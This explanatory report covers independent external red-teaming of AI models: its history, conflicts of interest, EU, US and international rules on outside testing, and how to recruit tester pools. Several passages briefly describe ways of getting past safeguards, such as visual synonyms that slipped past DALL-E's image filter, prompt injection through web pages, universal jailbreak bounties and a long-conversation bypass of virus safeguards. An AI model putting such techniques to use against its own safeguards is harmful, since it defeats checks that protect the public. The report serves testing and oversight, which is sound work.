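# Independent external red-teaming of AI systems: who tests, how conflicts of interest are handled, and what the tests should cover

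## What independent external red-teaming is

Red-teaming is a structured attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before someone with worse intentions does. With an AI system, this can mean talking a chatbot out of its refusals, hiding a forbidden request inside a harmless-looking one, or planting an instruction in a web page that an AI agent will read. Companies that develop large AI models have staff who do this work, but they also bring in outsiders, whose testing is called external red-teaming. External red-teaming is independent only if the testers' pay, prospects and access do not depend on what they find, which is much harder to achieve than bringing in outsiders.

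Developers have an obvious reason to prefer good test results. In a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to involve outsiders. Even well-meaning people in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves and talk each other out of warnings.

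### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in red-teaming comes from the Prussian army. In 1812 it adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*). During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing by having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems and report what needed repair.

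AI developers adopted the term "red-teaming" and part of the practice. OpenAI has used external red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). In 2023 the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

In a typical exercise, the organiser decides which dangers to look for and recruits people who understand them. The organiser then picks the version of the system the testers will attack, with or without its safeguards, and gives them an interface and instructions. Testers write down each successful attack, the system's answer and a rating of how serious it is. Some write their attacks by hand, some use other AI models to generate them in bulk, and many do both. Testers of GPT-4o's voice feature found that the model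 sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which nobody had intended. Testers of the DALL-E image generators got past the block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", innocent descriptions of things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release.

AI red-teaming still has no settled definition. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called it "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that this wording leaves organisers to decide which failures count, who besides the developer takes part and with what resources, and what happens to the findings. They compared six real exercises and found no agreement on scope, structure or criteria for success. In April 2025, the international standards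 bodies ISO and IEC registered a project for a specification on AI red-teaming, including definitions.

### Benchmarks, expert probing and audits

People also use the term loosely for several other activities. To see how they differ, suppose a developer says its chatbot will not help anyone grow a dangerous virus.

One way to examine that claim is with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and allow comparison between models, but the score alone doesn't show whether a determined person could get the same knowledge out of the chatbot once its safeguards are on.

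Expert probing differs from red-teaming, in which testers try to break through a chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who worked with a "helpful-only" model, a version built without safeguards to answer any request, however harmful. They tried biological scenarios of their own and scored how much the model would help a novice.

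An auditor would examine more than the chatbot. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that what it states is accurate or that it meets a standard. So the auditor of the virus claim would want to know how the developer tested it, what the results were, and whether managers followed their own policy when they read them. "Evaluation" is the broadest of these words. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it, so red-teaming is one kind of evaluation.

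Developers do not use the terms consistently. In its 2025 post, OpenAI lists three forms of third-party assessment (independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and expert probing) and treats red-teaming separately, as stress-testing of specific safeguards. A year earlier, Ahmad and colleagues at the same company had used the term "external red-teamers" for scientists who judged how well a model designed biological experiments. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A reader who sees "external red-teaming" in one therefore has to check what the testers did, including whether the safeguards were on and whether the testers chose their own attacks.

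Confusing red-teaming with auditing does more damage, because an audit implies a verdict. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release. Some people took these tests for audits, but METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that they were informal pilots and that nobody should consider it to have "audited" either model. To judge GPT-4's risk reliably, the team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, would still have needed to test the final version and fine-tune the model (train it further) itself.

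There is also a practical reason to keep red-teaming separate from auditing. Feffer and colleagues cite an older security text which holds that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about their weaknesses. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week without one proves little, since the testers may just have run short of time or ideas.

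### Why external does not mean independent

Ruth Adler, an invented example, is a microbiologist who left her university to set up a two-person consultancy. She is external to the AI company whose model she tests, since she has never worked there and owns none of its shares, but its fees make up most of her income. She reaches the unreleased model through an account that the company can close, and her contract lets her publish only what the company has approved. Nine days before the launch, she finds that a patient user can get past the safeguards on virus work in about forty messages. Nobody asks her to soften her findings, but she must rate the problem "serious" or "moderate", knowing that her choice could affect whether the company hires her to test its next model in the autumn.

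Ruth's terms are ordinary. OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors payment, free use of its models or both, and that it reviews and approves what they publish. It also says that no payment ever depends on the results. That promise rules out paying for favorable findings, but it doesn't address Ruth's worry about the next contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also warns that evaluators may soften findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff.

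A company can influence a tester through access even when it pays them nothing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lose them their access. Her argument is about incentives and does not show how often testers give in to that pressure. But it does explain why a tester's honesty is not enough to assure outsiders, who see only the report.

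An evaluator can also be independent of developers in some ways but not others. METR is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" from those companies (tokens are the units in which developers meter the use of a model), so it still depends on them for access.

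Adan and colleagues define independent evaluators as those who use their own judgement, report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing power and model access, and can run and repeat their tests over time. The ability to run tests can be missing, as with Kenya's AI Safety Institute. In a joint exercise with other governments in 2025, its researchers wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself. Across twelve African evaluation projects, Adan and colleagues found that teams who designed a test without controlling the infrastructure it ran on never reached more than partial independence.

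The boundary between inside and outside testers is moving. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators in their companies with "employee-like" privileges. These evaluators may see far more than Ruth does, but they will also spend their days among the people whose work they judge.

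### Who the testers are

Individual experts such as Ruth bring knowledge that a developer lacks, for example about virology, law or a region's politics. Non-profits such as METR develop methods over several years and apply them to one model after another. Commercial firms sell testing. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5's hacking abilities for OpenAI, and Anthropic has partnered with the consultancy Accenture on a full-service evaluation practice. University groups more often study a particular kind of attack or a new capability in depth.

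Government institutes, by contrast, do not need developers' fees. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Both countries belong to an international network that, according to NAAIMES (2026), consists of nine countries and the European Union. The institutes still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and they answer to governments with interests of their own. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from both political and commercial influence.

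Members of the public also take part, as paid crowdworkers, as visitors to events like DEF CON, or through bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws. Their large numbers let them try many attacks. In one early exercise, Anthropic recorded 38,961 attacks by crowdworkers and released them for others to use. But Feffer and colleagues found that crowds with limited time choose attacks that succeed easily, and can leave harder risks untested.

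### What outside testing is for

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most capable models, says in its 2025 report *Third-Party Assessments* that such assessments have three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation is when outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, ask whether those tests measure what they are supposed to, or check the reasoning from the results to the claim that a model is safe. OpenAI did something like this with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its staff had trained the model towards dangerous uses to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Outside reviewers then spent several weeks examining the method, and OpenAI changed parts of it in response. Reviewers in this role work within the developer's framework, and those who only read about a test cannot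 catch errors that appear only when someone runs it.

Robustness means that outsiders test the same safety claims with their own methods. Red-teaming is one way to do this, and falls under the Forum's heading of "adversarial testing". The Forum reports that such tests show safety training often changes a model only superficially, leaving harmful capabilities within reach. It also says that the results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and that the worst attacks may be discovered only after release, when many more people are trying to find them.

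Supplementation means that a developer hires outside experts because it lacks a specialist, for example in biosecurity, or needs more staff before a launch. The Forum says that this work is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity. A system card that thanks a dozen outside experts may therefore describe temporary additions to the developer's own team. Their work can be worth paying for, but it doesn't give the public an independent assessment.

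The Forum's scheme is useful for sorting what outsiders do. It is limited as a guide to independence because it describes the practice of the companies being tested and lets them decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to let them investigate.

### Four decisions that determine trust

Anyone who sets up external red-teaming or judges its results has to consider who does the testing, who appoints and pays the testers, which ties to the developer are acceptable, and what the testers may examine. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies currently largely control what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays, and what the public sees.

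The choice of testers determines which weaknesses are likely to be found, since security engineers and paediatricians will attack the same chatbot in different places. How testers are appointed and paid affects the testing itself as well as the tone of the final report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a warning that the conditions under which outsiders work can steer them towards fast, quantitative methods and away from slower study of how people and systems interact.

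A rule against all ties to developers would leave few testers. The Forum says that experts who combine deep knowledge of a field with skill at drawing out a model's abilities are scarce. Many of them will have worked for a developer, taken its money or made friends there. Somebody therefore has to decide which ties a tester may keep, which ones they only need to declare, and which ones rule them out.

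A narrow scope can make a test inadequate even when the other three questions have good answers. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming has narrowed to flaws in the model and neglects the people and institutions around it, although military red-teaming was meant to question the whole plan. If Ruth had no financial tie to the company and could publish freely, but her brief covered only virus work, her report could be entirely reliable and still omit the same chatbot's effects on a lonely teenager or a local election.

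## Finding out what laws and public commitments require

Anyone setting up external red-teaming should read the rules before recruiting testers, because the rules affect how early the search must start and what the developer must later disclose about the testers. As of December 2026, the rules require little. Of the laws and commitments below, only the European Union's code of practice sets out in any detail when a developer must bring in independent outsiders, and signing it is voluntary. California and New York require large developers to publish how they use outsiders, but don't require them to use any. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six companies promise to hire an auditor.

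| Instrument | Whom it binds | When outside testing is required | Who qualifies | Conflicts of interest | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Never automatically, but the Commission can run its own evaluation | For the Commission's evaluations, experts it appoints | Those experts must be independent of every AI provider | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
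| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Companies that sign it | Before release, for each systemic risk, with two exceptions | Skilled evaluators with good information security who agree to confidentiality | Evaluators must be independent; no cooling-off period | No penalty of its own; the Commission enforces the Act |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of very large models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Never, but the developer must publish how it uses third parties | No criteria | No rule | Up to $1 million per violation |
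| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | No criteria | No rule | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | An external auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | An "independent" auditor or evaluator, undefined | No rule | No legal penalty |
| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies, voluntarily | Where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | "Qualified independent evaluators", undefined | No rule | No penalty |

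### The European Union's Act and Code

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them and carry out "adversarial testing", which in practice means red-teaming. The annex on technical documentation requires a description of "internal and/or external" testing, so a developer can comply using only its own staff.

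The code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. A company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the rules on outside testing, and Meta refused to sign.

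Under that chapter, the developer must evaluate the model internally for each systemic risk and also have qualified, independent external evaluators test it. The systemic risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people.

A developer can skip outside testing for a given risk in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already gone through the full assessment. This might cover a smaller version of a model already on sale, provided the developer knows both models well enough to compare them. The second is when the developer searched early, for example with a public call, and still found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception might suit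 companies that never built a standing pool of vetted testers, since a company with one would find it hard to claim.

To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned and experience of testing models. They must also keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their permission. This last rule matters because a developer that watches the attacks as they happen could block those particular attacks without fixing the underlying flaw.

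The developer then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer has to explain in the report why it chose these evaluators or, if it used none, which exception applied. It also attaches any reports the evaluators wrote, as far as confidentiality allows.

The Code also requires signatories to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with few safeguards, and to publish the criteria for selecting applicants. The chapter's safe harbour protects good-faith testers from being sued or cut off, as long as they do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure policy, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 working days. This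 would be a large improvement for a tester in Ruth Adler's position, whose contract lets her publish only what her client approves.

The Commission can also test a model itself. Article 92 allows this if the documents a company supplies do not show whether it is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the EU's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and demand access to the model, including its source code. These experts must be independent of every AI provider, a much stricter condition than any that applies to testers hired by the companies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act's rules on general-purpose models or refuse it access. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

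The EU has detailed independence rules for other kinds of assessor, but none of them apply to evaluators working under the Code. Bodies that certify high-risk AI systems under the same Act may not do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. Separate laws regulate who may audit large online platforms and who may test banks' security by simulating attacks.

### California and New York

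California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks and check that safeguards work. When they release a new model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved.

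The law sets no minimum amount of outside testing, but it penalises a company for breaking its own framework. If a developer writes that an outside team will test every major model for biological risks and then releases one without that testing, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Because the company decides what to commit to, a cautious lawyer will advise it to keep its commitments vague. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required yearly third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it.

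SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. Ruth is a contractor, so she could not rely on that protection if she warned the authorities about her client's chatbot.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, and its provisions on third parties follow the same approach. It adds higher fines for repeat violations and an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

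Companies have begun to address several of these regimes in a single document. OpenAI (2026) presented its Frontier Governance Framework in May as an account of how its practices align with both SB 53 and the EU Code. Its topics include "external expert input", which could mean a paid afternoon's consultation or a month of independent attacks, so readers need to check what the company promises under that term.

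Another approach is for the state to license the assessors. SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, proposed letting state-approved private verification bodies certify AI developers. In its original form, it offered certified companies a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would give developers a reason to seek outside assessment, but also to choose the most lenient assessor, so the scheme's success would depend on how strictly the state supervised the bodies it approved.

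### The White House Accord

No federal law in the United States requires outside testing of the most capable models. Instead, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for all AI. The executives were the heads of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

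The two-page text commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits", set out in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The areas named are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the controls must also keep models from hacking into systems or entering them in unintended ways.
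- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements for now.

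The third layer is an audit of controls, and a company could satisfy it without any red-teaming. An auditor might confirm that the filter for virus questions runs on every conversation and that staff read its alerts, without trying to get past the filter as Ruth did. The word "evaluator" could cover a team that attacks the model, but the company decides whether to use one.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor and set up an internal team, both to "monitor model safety". They are also to announce by that date how they will introduce the technical controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards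 for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

These deadlines are short but easier to meet than they sound. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A signed contract would satisfy the December deadline. The auditors may also start with little to audit, because the minimum standards are due a month after the companies hire them.

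Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, makes the most specific criticism. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow scope for assessing them and then issues a favourable report. To prevent this, Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships before work begins, and independent review of their work.

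Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. A similar complaint appeared three days later in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary linked to Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm. It argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones, which makes the commercial interest plain. Both firms have an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check their central point against the text of the third layer, which uses the word "independent" without defining it. Their proposed remedy, accreditation, deserves more suspicion, because it shows that a firm follows recognised procedures but is little evidence that its staff can find a new way past a model's safeguards.

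Critics who don't sell audits had broader objections. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much after recent hacking incidents involving the companies' models. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan was more favourable and saw an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. According to the same article, the companies were already taking some of the promised measures or had already pledged to take them.

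The government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates urged the president on 9 September to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process. As long as the framework is secret, outside testers cannot tell which risks the government has examined and which it has left to them.

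### Bills in Congress and the Paris Declaration

Three proposals in Congress, none of which has passed, would replace some of these promises with law. "The strongest AI bills yet", published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares them. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and stop the release of dangerous ones, and all would leave stricter state laws in place. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to obtain approval before release. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is looser and has no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators would not depend on developers for contracts, but they would answer to whichever administration was in office.

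The most recent international commitment is the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, also known as the Paris Call. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, and nine companies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this declaration and the White House Accord. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could sign without changing what it does.

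The declaration's more useful promise is that signatories will release the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. If they do, a new team could see which attacks others had already tried, and outsiders could compare results across companies. The declaration gives no date for this.

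### What the rules leave undecided

Whether Ruth could work as an independent tester depends largely on who appoints her. She earns most of her income from one developer, so the European Commission could not appoint her to examine any model. If that developer hires her, it is the first to judge whether she is independent. Under the EU Code, it would have to justify its choice to the AI Office. In California, it would only have to report that outsiders took part, and the Accord contains no definition that anyone could use to challenge her appointment.

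No current law or public commitment sets a cooling-off period, a cap on the share of income from one company, or a standard declaration of interests for testers hired by a developer. They also let the developer choose the testers. An organiser who wants such rules has to write them into the terms of the tester pool.

The laws and commitments also differ in scope. Signatories of the EU Code must consider risks to fundamental rights and to society when they decide what to assess. The California and New York laws focus on catastrophes, which SB 53 defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm from a chatbot that slowly isolates thousands of teenagers would probably never meet that definition, and it is very different from the dangers that the Accord names.

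The rules also do not settle what happens when a tester and a developer disagree. Ruth got past the safeguards nine days before the launch. Under the Code, the company would have to consider her result when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. Under the Accord, a board committee would have to make sure the company fixed the problem, but with no deadline. Ruth could not delay the launch herself under either one.

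## Choosing who belongs in the pool

Even the EU Code, the most detailed of the current rules on outside testing, doesn't specify whom an organiser should recruit. The organiser has to list the risks, decide what kinds of people could find them, recruit, vet and train those people, and then pick a team from the pool for each test. The order matters because an organiser who starts with the people they already know will probably end up with a list of risks that matches those people's interests.

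### From a list of risks to a list of people

OpenAI begins with threat modelling, a structured way to identify and rank what could go wrong. According to Ahmad and colleagues, its staff consider where a new model is likely to be more capable, where earlier models broke the company's content rules, and how people will probably use the product. Ideally, they then ask about each area of testing, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

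One possible harm from the chatbot that Ruth Adler tests is that a patient novice could get step-by-step help with growing a dangerous virus and use it against the public. To test for this, the pool must include someone who knows which laboratory steps beginners fail at and someone willing to argue with a chatbot for hours. One person can meet both requirements, as Ruth does.

The expertise testers need depends on the product. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, hacking, and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and biased depictions of people. The company also considers testers' education, gender, age, location and languages. A varied pool can have direct technical benefits. The people who tested GPT-4o's voice feature had many different voices and accents, and OpenAI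 used their recordings to build tests of how the model performs with different speakers.

Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models improve, testers will need more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. A specialist who could spot the errors in a 2023 model's laboratory advice may not be able to tell whether a 2026 model's advice would work.

The weak point in OpenAI's procedure is the first step, because the company's own staff generally choose the initial areas of testing. This is reasonable because they have seen the early results, and the outside testers can widen the list later. But if the staff don't think of fraud against elderly people, for example, they won't recruit the person who would have raised it. The organiser of an independent pool should consult a few outsiders before settling the list of areas, including people who deal with complaints and victims.

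### How a team's make-up affects what it finds

Feffer and colleagues give the best comparison of real teams. They studied six cases (Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the DEF CON event) and found three kinds of team.

Hand-picked experts usually had few limits on time or computing power, and some worked with versions of the model that had no safeguards. They examined risks in more depth than other teams, but their choice of risks depended on who they were. Crowds had a fixed time per person or per task and could reach the model only through its ordinary interface, which helps explain why they went for easy successes. In the third kind of team, language models attacked other language models. This approach needs another program to identify offensive answers. That program is trained on existing collections of offensive text, so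 it may miss kinds of offence that are not in them.

The evidence is only six cases, most of which rely on what companies chose to disclose. The experts also had more knowledge, time and access than the crowds, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from who the testers were. A crowd with two weeks and a model without safeguards might do much better, and a specialist with one afternoon may also choose the easy attacks. An organiser should therefore plan the team and its resources together.

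Feffer and colleagues also suggest that organisers ask why each member is on the team and why others are not, how expertise is spread across it, what blind spots it may have, and what members stand to gain or lose by contributing. It is best to answer these questions in writing before the test, because almost any choice of team can be justified afterwards.

### Specialists, affected communities and lay testers

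The most disputed question in recruitment is how far to rely on specialists. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a joint study by the research institute Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, records the disagreement in detail. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people, mostly in 2023, and observed three public red-teaming events. Their study cannot show how common each view is.

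The interviewees described three kinds of expertise. AI expertise is knowing how people build AI models and where they tend to fail. Domain expertise comes from working in a field such as law or medicine. Cultural expertise comes from belonging to a group and knowing what would insult or harm its members.

An interviewee whom the study calls Zhì argued for specialists, complaining that companies were using people with no training in security testing and asking why anyone should believe their results. Roxana, a physician who also works on machine learning, pointed out that a model can do well on medical exam questions that don't reflect doctors' daily work. Judging answers also takes expertise, since a lay tester who gets a chatbot to produce a virus protocol usually can't tell whether it would work.

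Another interviewee, Samantha, who had helped organise a public event, thought the public did not need to be involved in the details of AI development. She said people "just want to be protected".

The argument for including lay testers is that they try things specialists are unlikely to try. At DEF CON, a community college student asked a model about her small home town in India and got a vague, made-up answer. At an event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, a participant asked about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia that now lies under a reservoir, and the model could not answer. Grace, an expert in auditing algorithms, said that ordinary users are more representative than people like her of those who will use these tools, and would give a better picture of what happens in practice.

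Crowdworkers and specialists can both produce poor tests. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote one sentence asking for an insulting term and then repeatedly swapped in new words, without considering whether the attack was useful. Specialists can know a system so well that they keep looking for failures they have seen before.

The dispute becomes easier to settle once the organiser separates two kinds of risk, a distinction Singh and colleagues take from Feffer and colleagues. Everyone agrees that it is harmful for a model to leak private data, so testers only need to find out whether someone can make it happen, which takes skill. People disagree about what counts as unfair or demeaning, and skill at attacking models won't resolve that. The people affected know something about these harms that the specialists don't. A pool therefore needs specialists to lead on viruses and hacking, and members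 of affected groups to lead on bias and insult.

Leading the testing has to include a say in what counts as harm. Pravin, another interviewee, objected that crowdworkers who must follow the company's judgement of right and wrong have to set aside their own values, which were the reason for recruiting them. But complete freedom leaves gaps, so the DEF CON organisers gave participants 21 categories of harm to make sure that someone covered each one. Paras saw the value of such lists but found that testers fall back on them and stop looking for anything new. Organisers can get some of the freedom and some of the coverage by holding open sessions first and handing out categories afterwards.

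Interviewees said that red teams were missing ordinary users and people outside universities. Amari, a community college student who took part in red-teaming at DEF CON, said that many people from the same community had never heard of the event. Some groups have the opposite problem: civil society groups working on online gender-based violence are often asked to test AI systems, according to Caroline, a designer and artist in that field.

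Confidentiality agreements deter some of the people a pool most needs. Testers under contract told Singh and colleagues that they often avoided discussing a safety problem with the company that had hired them. They feared the agreement would then stop them from speaking or writing about it in public, so the company lost the information as well.

### Advertising, vetting and training

The best-documented pool is OpenAI's Red Teaming Network. In September 2023, OpenAI openly invited experts to join, so that it could ask them to test its models at any stage instead of recruiting new people before each launch. The call listed 26 fields, from chemistry and child safety to linguistics and steganography (the hiding of messages). Applicants needed proven expertise in a relevant field, a commitment to AI safety and no conflicts of interest, but they did not need experience with AI. OpenAI also looked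 for geographical spread, people from under-represented groups and people who spoke more than one language.

Members could commit as little as five hours a year. OpenAI paid them for the projects they took part in, chose who worked on each one, and said it would favour new perspectives in later rounds. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements, and some of their work might stay confidential indefinitely.

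Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the network still exists. Applications closed on 1 December 2023. An early version of the page said OpenAI might reopen them "in the near future", but in November 2026 the page still gave the 2023 closing date and listed no later round. OpenAI used the network until at least September 2025. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) credits members with testing that video generator. They tried to bypass its safeguards and upload forbidden material, and OpenAI adjusted its filters and blocked-term lists in response.

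There is little evidence about the network since then. In November 2025, OpenAI described its work with outsiders and named a network of physicians and a council on well-being, but not the Red Teaming Network. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports automated tests but mentions no outside red-teamers. These omissions don't prove the network has closed, since a company can use a pool for only some products. OpenAI wrote in a 2026 post about its Astra model that it had continued external red-teaming.

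OpenAI has also recruited in narrower ways. *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to examine OpenAI's next models before release. In July 2025, OpenAI asked people with experience in red-teaming, security or chemical and biological risk to look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten forbidden questions. A year later, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a continuing private programme. These routes suit skilled attackers, while the 2023 call also had room for people such as anthropologists and teachers, who would have little to contribute to a biology bounty.

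Invitations are quick and can fill a specific gap, but they tend to go to friends of people already in the pool. An open call reaches strangers, though only those who happen to see it. A sensible organiser would publish a call with a closing date, see which fields drew too few applicants, and then approach professional associations and local organisations in those fields. Luke, an interviewee in the Data & Society study, recommended community colleges because each has its own odd local industry and problems, such as loggers who are also metalworkers and live with coastal erosion. A dated public call also leaves proof of a genuine search, which a developer needs if it wants to tell the EU's AI Office that nobody qualified was available.

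Vetting starts with a test of skill, in which applicants have an afternoon to find and carefully document one failure in a model that is already public. This short trial reveals more than a CV does. To assess cultural expertise, the organiser should ask what applicants know about a community and how they know it, because requiring degrees would exclude many of the right people. Pool members will also learn of attacks that criminals would want, so the organiser must check who the members are and how they store sensitive material.

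Ties to developers need different treatment. The organiser should record them on entry and decide test by test whether they disqualify anyone. OpenAI made "no conflicts of interest" a condition of joining its network, without defining the phrase in the call. Screening on entry made some sense because the network served only OpenAI, although members who took on paid work then acquired a financial tie to the company. In a pool that serves several developers, the same rule would exclude people needlessly. Ruth cannot test her main client's chatbot, but she might be acceptable for a test of an unrelated company's product.

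New members then need training. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI may tell its testers what the model can do, which safeguards it has, how to use the interface, which risks have priority and how to record a finding. A useful record includes the exchange with the model, the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for that rating.

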